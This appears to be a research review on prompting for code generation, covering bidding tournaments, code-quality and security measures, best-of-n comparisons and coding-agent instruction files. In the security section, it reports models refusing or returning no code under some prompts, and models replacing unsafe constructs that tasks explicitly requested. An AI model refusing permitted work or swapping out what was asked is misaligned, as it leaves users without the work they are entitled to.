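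Encouraging sophisticated algorithms can lead to slower programs, as in Sudoku. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a short program that fills in a digit, moves on, and backs up when it gets stuck. GPT-4.1 added two textbook heuristics for choosing the next cell and the next digit. In theory these reduce the number of guesses, but the bookkeeping made the program nearly 28 times slower in Python. DeepSeek-R1's average rank in the game was 1.4, and GPT-4.1's was 14.8.

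Every model received the whole template for every game, so the contest can't show what effect the call for creative algorithms had. The high rate of entry suggests that the interface section helped, but the repair rounds also contributed to it.

### Model-written bidders against student-written ones

*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) describes a tournament that varied the prompt and used an assignment from a postgraduate course. Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. The companies bid for parcels one at a time, and the lowest bid wins. Each program must then plan routes that deliver every parcel it won, within each vehicle's capacity. A good bidder may accept a loss on a parcel that lies on the way to others.

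The main prompt contained the information students had received, including the rules, the auction's strategic choices and template code to complete. It also gave the model an expert role and ended with an appeal to win the competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote two programs with each of five prompting methods. These 40 programs played 17 human-written ones in about 38,000 matches. Students wrote 12 of the human-written programs in 2020, and laboratory staff wrote the other five as simple baselines.

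The models' programs had few syntax errors but often behaved incorrectly. Some ignored the time limit even though the template code already handled it. Others won parcels and never delivered them, or loaded more than a vehicle could carry. Danassis and Goel sent each program's errors back to the model that wrote it. When 5 to 15 attempts didn't fix a bug, they started a new program. Only programs without known bugs entered the tournament, so the models' losses there came mostly from weak play.

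The researchers gave the students' programs no such help. A crash counted as a win for the opponent, and one student's program crashed 184 times. Students still took the top five places, and 33 of the 40 model-written programs finished below a baseline that bids the same fixed price for every parcel. However, the comparison also favours the students, because the researchers picked the 12 student programs mainly for their good results and the students had had two to three weeks.

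The paper doesn't average the results by prompting method, but its table of win rates makes this possible.

| Prompting method | All four models (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Other three models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher's prompt | 53.1 | 70.8 | 47.2 |
| Second researcher's prompt | 38.2 | 68.7 | 28.0 |
| First prompt, then a chance to improve after self-play | 46.4 | 75.6 | 36.7 |
| First prompt, then GPT-5's criticism | 28.3 | 48.4 | 21.5 |
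| First prompt, rewritten by GPT-5 | 44.6 | 73.6 | 35.0 |

The choice of model mattered more than most of these differences between prompts. None of the elaborations beat the first researcher's prompt on average, and a round of criticism almost halved the win rate. Even that drop is uncertain, because chance had a huge effect. DeepSeek wrote two programs from the first prompt, and one won 71% of its matches while the other won 12%. With only two programs per model and method, the tournament can't rank the prompts reliably. Its results suggest that writing several programs and testing them against each other could improve results more than rewording the prompt.

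The models also had trouble following explicit guidance on method. In a preliminary exercise, the prompt required the A* route-finding algorithm with an admissible heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining distance that never exceeds the true distance. An overestimate can make A* discard the best route. The prompt repeated the requirement several times, but three of the four models violated it on their first try.

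GPT-5 Pro made the best student's program worse when the researchers gave it the code and asked for improvements. The new version averaged 89.7 wins out of 112 per tournament, compared with 108.2 for the original, and finished tenth.

### Contests with feedback between rounds

Later contests let models revise their programs after seeing them play. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models only a brief description of the setting. The models had to find the rules and example programs in a starter codebase, and they could study the match logs between rounds. None reached the top of either of two ladders of human-written programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, won no rounds against an expert's program.

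An invalid submission loses the round in CodeClash, so win rates don't distinguish programs that broke from programs that played badly. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) reports several rounds that ended 0–0 because of invalid submissions or service failures. In some cases the model had deleted the block of code that starts the program. A safeguard made that rarer, but large edits continued to introduce faults. One kind of rewrite compiled without error but caused the server to return data in the wrong format. A short trial match before each submission would catch both the missing startup code and the wrongly formatted data.

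Models did far better in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which used 12 games and 1,920 archived programs from an annual contest at Tsinghua University. Each model received the rules, the development kit and one working program, the entry ranked 40th. It could play up to 128 test matches against opponents it chose and take up to 16 full evaluations against every archived program. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, and none of the seven models tested came first in the other six.

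First place here means a higher rating than any archived program. The ratings come from the opponents the model practised against, so they don't show how it would do against new ones. The improvement over the earlier contests may be due to much stronger models, the chance to revise programs many times, or the working program, which showed the models an interface that was known to function.

Models reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. Yang, Liu and colleagues link this to the difficulty of turning complex rules into a strategy. But the games with long rules also had more rival programs (170 to 323, compared with 44 to 141), which made first place harder to reach.

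Useful strategy came mostly from the matches. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, GLM-5.3 raised its program from 41st place to second. The largest single gain, from 14th to third, came after the model decided to spend upgrades on only two heroes. Two other ideas dropped the program to 46th and 43rd, and each time the model went back to its best version.

A trial with GLM-5.3 compared full replays of the test matches with a report of only win or no win. Replays gave higher ratings in all three games tested. The gap was large in Pacman, at 526 points. Chance may explain more of the 238-point gap in AntWar, because GLM-5.3's main rating in that game differs by 346 points from its rating in the trial's replay condition, though both appear to come from the same setup.

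## Code quality beyond passing tests: a systematic review and comparisons at equal compute

A program that wins its matches or passes its tests can still be slow, hard to change or vulnerable to attack, so many templates ask for clean, efficient or secure code. The effect of these requests is harder to evaluate than that of a signature or an example, because each quality has several measures, which often give conflicting results.

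### What the measures count

| Quality | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Warnings from an analyser, a tool such as Pylint that inspects code without running it | Whether a person can follow the logic |
| Maintainability | Cognitive complexity, a score that rises with nested blocks and jumps in the flow | Poor names and misleading comments |
| Efficiency | Run time | Real differences smaller than the variation between runs |
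| Efficiency | Number of processor instructions | Time spent waiting for memory or a disk |
| Security | Warnings from an analyser such as Bandit | Flaws that match no rule |
| Security | Attacks run against the program | Flaws that none of the attacks target |

*Beyond Passing Tests*, by Prashank Kadam, reviews the evidence on measures of code quality. In one study, effectively empty output had no code smells and a perfect score on a common maintainability index. Run time varied by about 12% from run to run, compared with 0.03% for instruction counts. The security scanner Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of generated programs, while CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, flagged 9% to 17% of the same programs.

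An analyser can miss an integer overflow in a line of C such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic the product wraps round to zero at 2³², so for n = 2³⁰ + 1 the program reserves 4 bytes instead of more than four billion, and then writes past the end. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) searched for such values with Z3, software that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. Z3 proved flaws in 90 of 250 generated programs, and six standard tools together missed 88 of them.

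The overflow proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit machine C normally calculates this product in 64 bits, where the same n does not make it wrap. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes their detector. Their result is good evidence that standard tools miss some flaws, but weaker evidence of how often attackers could exploit generated code.

### A review of 628 studies

In a systematic review, Kadam searched three databases for techniques to improve the maintainability, efficiency or security of model-written code, and included 628 studies. Only 70 (11%) measured any quality beyond the one the technique was meant to improve. A developer who adopts a prompt because it reduces security warnings will therefore rarely learn from the original paper whether it makes the code harder to read.

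More studies measured correctness, 526 in all. But of the 561 results that showed a gain in the target quality, only 257 also showed a gain in correctness. Correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in 143, and it was not reported in the other 161.

Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts, judged most of the full texts and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. That review may not have caught many errors. Kadam overturned none of the decisions on titles and abstracts, while a second reader, a colleague from Kadam's company, disagreed with about 9% of a sample of 322. The second reader agreed with Claude's extracted data about 86% of the time. If 14% of the studies that Claude recorded as measuring no other quality had measured one, the number that did would rise from 70 to about 150, still less than a quarter of the studies.

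### Why a technique has to beat sampling

Many of these techniques call the model several times. In self-refinement, for example, the model writes a program, criticises it and revises it. Comparing the result with a single program from a plain prompt mixes the benefit of the criticism with the benefit of extra attempts.

Suppose four plain attempts at a task produce 6, 9, 4 and 7 analyser warnings. The average is 6.5, but keeping the cleanest attempt gives 4. If self-refinement uses four calls and ends with 5 warnings, it has 1.5 fewer than the average single attempt but 1 more than the cleanest of the four plain attempts.

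This sampling baseline is called best-of-n. Kadam's version has four steps:

1. Generate n programs from the plain prompt.
2. Run the example tests shown in the prompt, and discard programs that fail.
3. Run Pylint, Bandit and Safety on the rest, and add up the findings with weights.
4. Keep the program with the lowest total.

The selection step does not use the hidden tests that score the final program. Every call counts towards the budget, including those by critics and reviewers. A technique that needs only one call, such as a quality instruction, uses its remaining calls for the same sampling and ranking. At four calls, the difference between best-of-four with and without the instruction therefore shows the effect of the instruction's text.

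### What happened at one call and at four

Kadam tested ten techniques on four models: best-of-n, a quality instruction, the structured plan of Li and colleagues, a loop that returns analyser findings to the model, self-refinement, a reviewer agent, retrieval of style guides and secure examples, and three kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives maintainability issues per 1,000 lines for some of these techniques; lower is better.

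| Technique | Calls | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain program | 1 | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Quality instruction | 4 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Structured plan | 4 | 18.7 | 27.0 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| Self-refinement | 4 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Reviewer agent | 4 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| Plain best-of-four | 4 | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
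| Analyser loop | up to 4 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

Only the analyser loop looks useful compared with the best of four programs sampled from the plain prompt, although every technique looks useful compared with a single such program. Sampling with the quality instruction added to the prompt left 4.7 to 7.8 more issues per 1,000 lines than sampling from the plain prompt.

With a single call and no ranking, the instruction raised the number of issues on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The structured plan raised it on all four by 1.2 to 8.0. Programs written with the instruction were 9% to 14% longer and had 0.26 to 0.39 more issues each, so shorter programs do not explain the higher rate. Cognitive complexity and the scores from a model judge hardly changed.

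Asking for clean code doesn't always backfire. The benchmarks behind the issue counts already state a specific requirement in every prompt, such as a naming style or a maximum function length, so the experiment added a general instruction to a specific one. In CodePromptEval, where the plain prompt had no such requirement, a role that called for maintainable code reduced code smells.

The analyser loop removed more than 60% of the issues on every model, but the judge scored its programs lower than those from plain best-of-four on all four. Its HumanEval+ pass rate was also 2.3 to 7.9 points lower on three of them.

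Nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, showed the same pattern. Across all thirteen, the models that solved more contest problems also wrote cleaner and safer code from a plain prompt, with correlations above 0.9. The efficiency of their code was almost unrelated to how many problems they solved.

Kadam ran 66 techniques from the reviewed papers on Gemma 4 31B. By their raw scores, 51 improved their target over a single program. Compared with best-of-n, only CodeChain, which reuses parts of earlier attempts, did better on its main target by more than the 95% interval. Another 22 did worse by more than that, and 43 fell within it. If none of the 66 techniques had a real advantage, chance alone would still produce one or two results like CodeChain's.

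### Is best-of-n a fair opponent?

The ranking rule counts findings from Pylint and Bandit, and the software that produced the table's issue counts also reads those tools' reports. The best-of-n outputs were therefore selected partly by the same measure used to score them.

Kadam answers with four measures that the ranker never uses: cognitive complexity, the judge's score, and two security benchmarks that run tests or attacks. Using four models gives 16 comparisons per technique. Plain best-of-four matched or beat each prompting, planning, refinement, reviewer and retrieval technique in 13 to 16 of these comparisons. The quality instruction was never significantly better than best-of-four and was significantly worse in nine comparisons.

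"As well as" means only that the difference fell within the 95% interval, which can be wide. On one of the security benchmarks, the interval for Gemma 4 31B extends 7.4 points either way. A technique with a real gain of three or four points could easily be among the 43 that fell within the interval.

The methods also didn't use equal compute. The analyser loop, self-refinement and the reviewer agent often stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls, so best-of-n received more compute. Kadam matched the number of calls, not tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning token counts are not disclosed.

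Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested, the judge of readability, and the screener for the review. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, broadly agreed with its readability ratings (correlation 0.72). Kadam and a colleague rated several hundred programs by hand without knowing which technique had produced them. Their average rating for every technique was within 0.19 points of best-of-n's on a five-point scale, and none of the differences was significant.

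Best-of-n also needs software to run tests and analysers, which a coding tool has but a developer who pastes one prompt into a chat window usually doesn't. The one-call results matter more for that developer, and they give no reason to add a general quality instruction to a prompt that already states a specific requirement.

### Whether quality requests cost correct programs

Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RobuNFR*, measured this trade-off on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They added a request for better design, readability, error handling or performance to tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten wordings of each request. The requests generally improved the quality they named, but reduced pass@1 by up to 39% compared with the task alone. Results also varied more between wordings, with the average standard deviation rising from 0.48 to 2.48.

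One HumanEval problem asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1. There are 10ⁿ⁻¹ that start with 1 and 9 × 10ⁿ⁻² that end with 1, and 10ⁿ⁻² do both, so for n of 2 or more the answer is 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². GPT-3.5 Turbo produced three different results:

| Request | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Checks every number in turn | Times out |
| "Optimize for performance" | Uses a formula that gives 28 for n = 2 | Wrong answer |
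| "Keep performance in mind" | Uses the correct formula | Passes |

Asking for speed made the problem solvable, because the plain program was too slow for the tests. It also led the model to derive a formula, which it got wrong under one of the two wordings. The model wrote only one program for each wording, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the requests were also unlike those in a typical template. All ten error-handling requests asked for a variety of techniques, for example "Implement multiple exception handling strategies". A function that follows such an instruction may catch an error and return a message where the tests expect an exception. The 39% drop is the worst case Lin and colleagues found, so a request for readable code would probably cause a smaller one.

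They also found that stating the quality requirement in the first prompt generally kept more programs correct than asking the model to improve a finished program. The follow-up request reduced code smells and readability warnings more, while the single prompt did better on exception handling and run time.

Kadam's data show no loss of that size for newer models. The table compares pass rates (%) for best-of-four sampling without and with the quality instruction. HumanEval+ may be contaminated, but the contests took place after every model's training ended. DeepSWE is a set of 113 repository-level tasks released in July 2026.

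| Model | HumanEval+ | New contests | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.1 → 99.1 | 68.0 → 68.7 | 71.9 → 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9 → 83.2 | 25.3 → 22.1 | 19.7 → 18.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.0 → 98.0 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 15.5 → 14.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.4 → 89.7 | 24.1 → 23.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |

Only the HumanEval+ gain for Gemma 4 31B exceeds its 95% interval. On DeepSWE, where Kadam ran all thirteen models, the instruction's effect ranged from −4.4 to +2.5 points and averaged −0.8.

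Best-of-four discards programs that fail the visible tests, which could hide some of the harm an instruction does to a single attempt. With one call, the share of programs that were both correct and secure on the CWEval benchmark fell by 1.0 to 8.8 points on three models and rose by 11.4 on Gemma 4 31B. The evidence therefore rules out a loss as large as RobuNFR's when a tool samples and tests several programs, but the harm to a single attempt remains uncertain.

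Combining many requirements is riskier. On RACE, a benchmark that Kadam's review covers, almost every model scored near zero when the prompt stated five quality requirements and a program had to be correct and meet all five.

### General security reminders

Blain and Noiseux gave five models 50 requests for security-critical code, such as password storage and memory allocation, under two system prompts. One asked only for complete, runnable code. The other told the models to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 of 250 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%). Mistral Large wrote six fewer vulnerable programs and GPT-4o four fewer. The counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each changed by at most one.

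The reminder named integer overflow, yet the results for memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux suggest that the models learned to omit the overflow check because public C code rarely includes it. When asked to review their own code, the models often recognised the flaw, identifying 70 of 89 proven vulnerabilities. But the review included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

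These figures count flaws but do not show whether the programs worked. BaxBench measures both. Models write complete web back ends for 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks, and the benchmark then tests and attacks each program. For all four models in Kadam's experiment, adding the quality instruction to best-of-four sampling lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Model | Best-of-four (%) | With quality instruction (%) |
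|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 37.1 | 33.6 |

The drop exceeds the 95% interval for every model except Gemma 4 26B. The combined score can't show whether the instruction broke working programs or made them less secure. Kadam also cites RealSec-bench, where general security guidance often stopped code from compiling and did not prevent vulnerabilities, and SusVibes, where most of the working solutions by coding agents were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

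Dhuri's specific rules, by contrast, removed 84% of the defects that matched them. The two trials used different models, tasks and detectors, so the gap between 84% and four points doesn't measure how much specificity helps. The overflow result shows that naming a danger is sometimes not enough. Dhuri's rules specified what to write, such as a decimal type for money, which may be easier to follow than a warning.

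### Fewer severe warnings, or fewer weaknesses

Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 424 Python tasks that invite insecure code, under five system prompts. The shortest contained only a role and a request for complete, correct solutions. Another added style rules and an instruction to return only code. The other three also included a request for secure code, one with references to published security standards and another with a warning about malicious input.

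The structured prompt had its largest effect on whether GPT-4o returned code at all. With the shortest prompt, 338 of its 424 replies contained no valid program, compared with 44 with the structured prompt. The 338 include refusals and other replies without code, such as explanations, so the improvement may come partly from making the expected output clear.

For GPT-4o, the security requests changed the severity of Bandit's warnings more than the number of programs with a warning. With the prompt about malicious input instead of the structured prompt, high-severity warnings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of the total, and low-severity warnings rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. The share of programs that Bandit or CodeQL flagged fell only from 76.3% to 72.0%. Urmi and colleagues conclude that the prompts mostly redistribute risk.

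Part of that redistribution may be a real improvement. The severity figures are shares, so the share of low-severity findings can rise even if their number doesn't. If 100 findings fell to 74 and the 32 low-severity ones remained, the low-severity share would rise to about 43% while the number of high-severity findings halved. Bandit also reports any import of Python's `subprocess` module as a low-severity command injection risk. A model that replaces a dangerous `os.system` call with a safe `subprocess` call can therefore turn a high-severity finding into a low-severity one in the same category.

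Llama's results have the opposite problem. Most of the apparent improvement comes from an increase in replies without valid code. Between the same two prompts, such replies rose from 51 to 150, while the number of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 279 to 176. The number of unflagged programs barely changed, from 94 to 98.

The security prompts also changed what the programs did. Urmi and colleagues read the replies to 15 tasks and counted those that removed or replaced an unsafe construct the task had explicitly requested. GPT-4o did this on three tasks with the structured prompt and on nine or ten with the security prompts. For Llama, the count rose from one task to three or four.

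A safer construct is often better, but it can break the code that calls the function. Python's `eval` turns the text "2 + 3" into 5, while the safer `ast.literal_eval` accepts only literal values such as numbers and lists and raises an error for the same text. An analyser would count the replacement as an improvement, and only a test that calls the function with an expression would reveal the failure.

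## Trials of instruction files with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it search a project, edit files, run commands and read the results, usually over dozens of steps. It can often catch a function that breaks its callers, because it can run them. These abilities change how much a template needs to supply.

### What an agent can find, and what it can't

Signatures in the prompt raised pass rates in the factorial experiments because the model had no access to the project. An agent can usually look up the same facts, though this takes a few extra steps. For example, an agent fixing a rounding bug in `split_bill` can open the file to read the signature, search for every call, and run the tests. If it passes the wrong number of arguments, it gets a TypeError and corrects the call.

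Some facts are not in the repository. If no existing code rounds half a cent, the agent can't find out which way the company rounds. It also can't find a function name that appears only in hidden tests, which is why the interface notes in SWE-bench Pro raised agents' pass rates.

Many projects now include an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads into the model's context before every task, whether or not it is relevant. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, put the number of public repositories with such files above 60,000. The files in their sample averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. They typically describe the layout of the code, the tools to use, how to run the tests and the preferred style. Developers write some by hand, and many agents have a command that generates one.

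### The ETH Zurich evaluation

Gloaguen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested instruction files written by developers and by models. Popular projects rarely had such files when the common benchmarks appeared, so the team built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written them. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where they could test only model-written files. Each agent tried each task once per condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

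| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model-written | CTXBENCH, no file | CTXBENCH, model-written | CTXBENCH, developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

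On CTXBENCH, the four agents together succeeded in 329 of 552 attempts with no instruction file, 319 with a model-written file and 342 with a developer-written one. Neither kind of file differed significantly from no file (p = 0.37 and 0.21). Developer-written files beat model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons in the paper.

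The cost increase is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. Developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The paper gives 19% as the maximum for developer-written files, but its table shows GPT-5.2's cost rising from $0.38 to $0.54, or 42%.

The extra cost came from agents following the files' instructions. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.2 used about 20% more reasoning tokens with a developer-written file. But descriptions of the code's layout did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps, and GPT-5.1 mini often wasted steps searching for and rereading a file that was already in its context.

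Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the instruction files mostly repeated existing documentation. To test this, they deleted the documentation after a model wrote the instruction file, then reran every agent except Claude Code. Model-written files now raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than developer-written ones. The gain is small, but it fits the factorial experiments, where a line lost most of its value when another line already supplied the same fact.

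In a side experiment, rewriting the task descriptions changed success rates far more than any instruction file did. A model rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions into a standard form with precise expected behaviour. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The rewriting model had seen the original fix, so it had information that a developer reporting a new bug would not have. Even so, the comparison suggests that agents gain more from a fuller task description than from general notes on the project.

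### Khatri's ablation on real repositories

The closest later replication, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), used newer models and varied how the file reached the agent. The tasks came from merged changes to three Python projects, and an agent passed only if its code passed all the tests from the original change. One condition removed AGENTS.md, another placed its full text in the prompt, and a third let the agent consult a wiki when it chose to. For opshin, a compiler project, the wiki held the same text as AGENTS.md. For the other two projects, the wiki was automatically generated, broader, and roughly 10 and 18 times as long as AGENTS.md in words, so there this condition changed the content as well as the delivery. Each agent tried each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

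| What the agent received | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 passed | 30 of 51 passed |
| Full AGENTS.md | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Wiki to consult | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

None of these differences is significant, but the experiment could have missed a large one. Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. But in simulations of the same design, a true effect of 30 points reached significance only 57% of the time. Most tasks either passed in every run or failed in every run, so the outcome depended on the few with mixed results. On the four tasks chosen because they were borderline for Codex, it passed seven of 12 runs with no file and five of 12 with each kind of context.

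To explain the result, Khatri read the near misses, in which an agent's code failed one to four tests, and concluded that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. In one opshin task, for example, the agent built a complete optimisation but introduced a bug.

Another of the four cases fits that explanation less well. The tests for a Firebase task required the program to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed, which is also a sensible design. Khatri classes this as a wrong choice of pattern, but one sentence in the task description might have prevented it. A general instruction file could hardly have contained that sentence, so the case still supports the conclusion about instruction files, though it doesn't show that the agent had all the information it needed.

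One file, opshin's AGENTS.md, did change how an agent worked, through a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the full text and 1.67 times with the wiki. The average attempt took 2,689 seconds without the file and between 2,000 and 2,100 with it. Khatri found this pattern only after looking for an explanation, and it rests on five tasks, but the mechanism is plausible because an agent would otherwise learn the running time by waiting.

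Khatri also cites an earlier trial by Lulla and colleagues, in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output tokens, which seems to conflict with the higher costs in the ETH Zurich trial. Khatri suggests that the two trials used different agents, and that which tasks are borderline depends on the agent. He describes the ETH Zurich agents as Claude-based, but only one of the four was. The difference in what the trials measured may explain more of the conflict, because the cost of a run includes the text the agent reads, which can grow while its output shrinks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists the ETH Zurich and Khatri trials as null or conflicting results and advises teams to measure their instruction files and maintain them like configuration.

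### Adding structural requirements to one backend

Instruction files often require a particular database, library or division of the code into layers. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured in *Constraint decay* how such requirements affect the program. The agent had to build the same web service in every task, with 19 operations on articles, comments and users, so the required behaviour never changed. The tests sent requests to the finished service and made 291 checks on its replies.

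The loosest prompts named only a web framework. Others added up to three requirements: a four-layer architecture, a database (PostgreSQL or SQLite), and an ORM (a library that translates between a program's objects and database tables). Eight frameworks and ten combinations of requirements gave 80 tasks, each with three attempts. The table shows the average percentage of checks that some of the agents passed.

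| Model and agent software | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |

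The eight combinations of model and software that passed more than half of the checks at the loosest level lost an average of 30 points. MiniMax, Kimi and GPT-5.2 attempted only 16 of the tasks, so their individual scores, such as GPT-5.2's dip to 27.1%, are uncertain.

Dhuri cites this result as a decline in adherence, but the agents mostly used the required structure, and their programs worked less well. Software gave a score of zero to any program without that structure. Without that penalty, the average loss would still have been 28 points.

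The number of rules also explains little by itself. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement. PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the layered architecture by 9.1, while the two ORM libraries lowered it by 1.5 and 0.6, which is within the margin of error. An agent that must use PostgreSQL has to design tables and write correct queries, whereas an agent with no database requirement could keep its data in memory. Faulty queries and database errors made up nearly half of the logic errors they examined for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Adding an ORM to a task that already has a database only changes how the agent writes those queries. Most of the decay therefore seems to come from the task being harder, and a team that needs a database can't avoid that by shortening its prompt.

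The choice of framework mattered about as much. Averaged over three models, programs passed 49.3% of the checks with Flask and 24.2% with FastAPI, another Python web framework. Dente and colleagues attribute the gap to FastAPI's reliance on implicit conventions.

### Quality guidance over many changes

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation.

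They scored the code on verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, and on erosion, which measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. For each function f they calculated

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC its number of source lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew over eight stages from 38 lines and a CC of 13 to 240 lines and a CC of 92, so its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. If the other functions were all simple and had a combined mass of 475, the program's erosion would be 0.75.

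The plain prompt asked only for a program that meets the specification. A second prompt, "anti-slop", banned patterns such as very large functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. A third, "plan-first", asked for a plan, a simple solution and then a clean-up, and included most of the same bans.

| Model | Prompt | Stages fully correct, out of 196 | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
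|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 22 | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 22 | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 16 | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 21 | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 18 | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 19 | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 29 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
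| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 16 | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code than the plain prompt on every model. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average scores came close to or below those of 473 human-written Python repositories, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity. Some of the gain is unsurprising because the prompt bans several things that the scores measure.

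The guidance lowered the starting scores but generally did not slow the decline in code quality. Scores still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. One line of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to the decline, because it told the agent from the second stage on to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages the restructuring that would keep the code clean. But code written with the plan-first prompt also declined, even though that prompt asked for a clean-up at every stage.

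The guidance may also have led to fewer correct programs. GPT-5.5 got 11 fewer stages fully correct with the anti-slop prompt, but the tests at each stage include all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only the new tests counted, it got eight fewer stages correct out of 196.

### Templates in everyday use

In *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?*, Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba (2025) analysed 12,045 prompts from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly. A model sorted the prompts by pattern, and its labels agreed with human labels in 97% of a sample. About 83% of the prompts were plain requests with no examples, persona or call for step-by-step reasoning, and 5% included a persona.

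Della Porta and colleagues then ran SonarQube, a code analyser, on 7,624 files from the replies. The average file had 0.41 maintainability issues, and maintainability, reliability and security did not differ significantly between prompt patterns.

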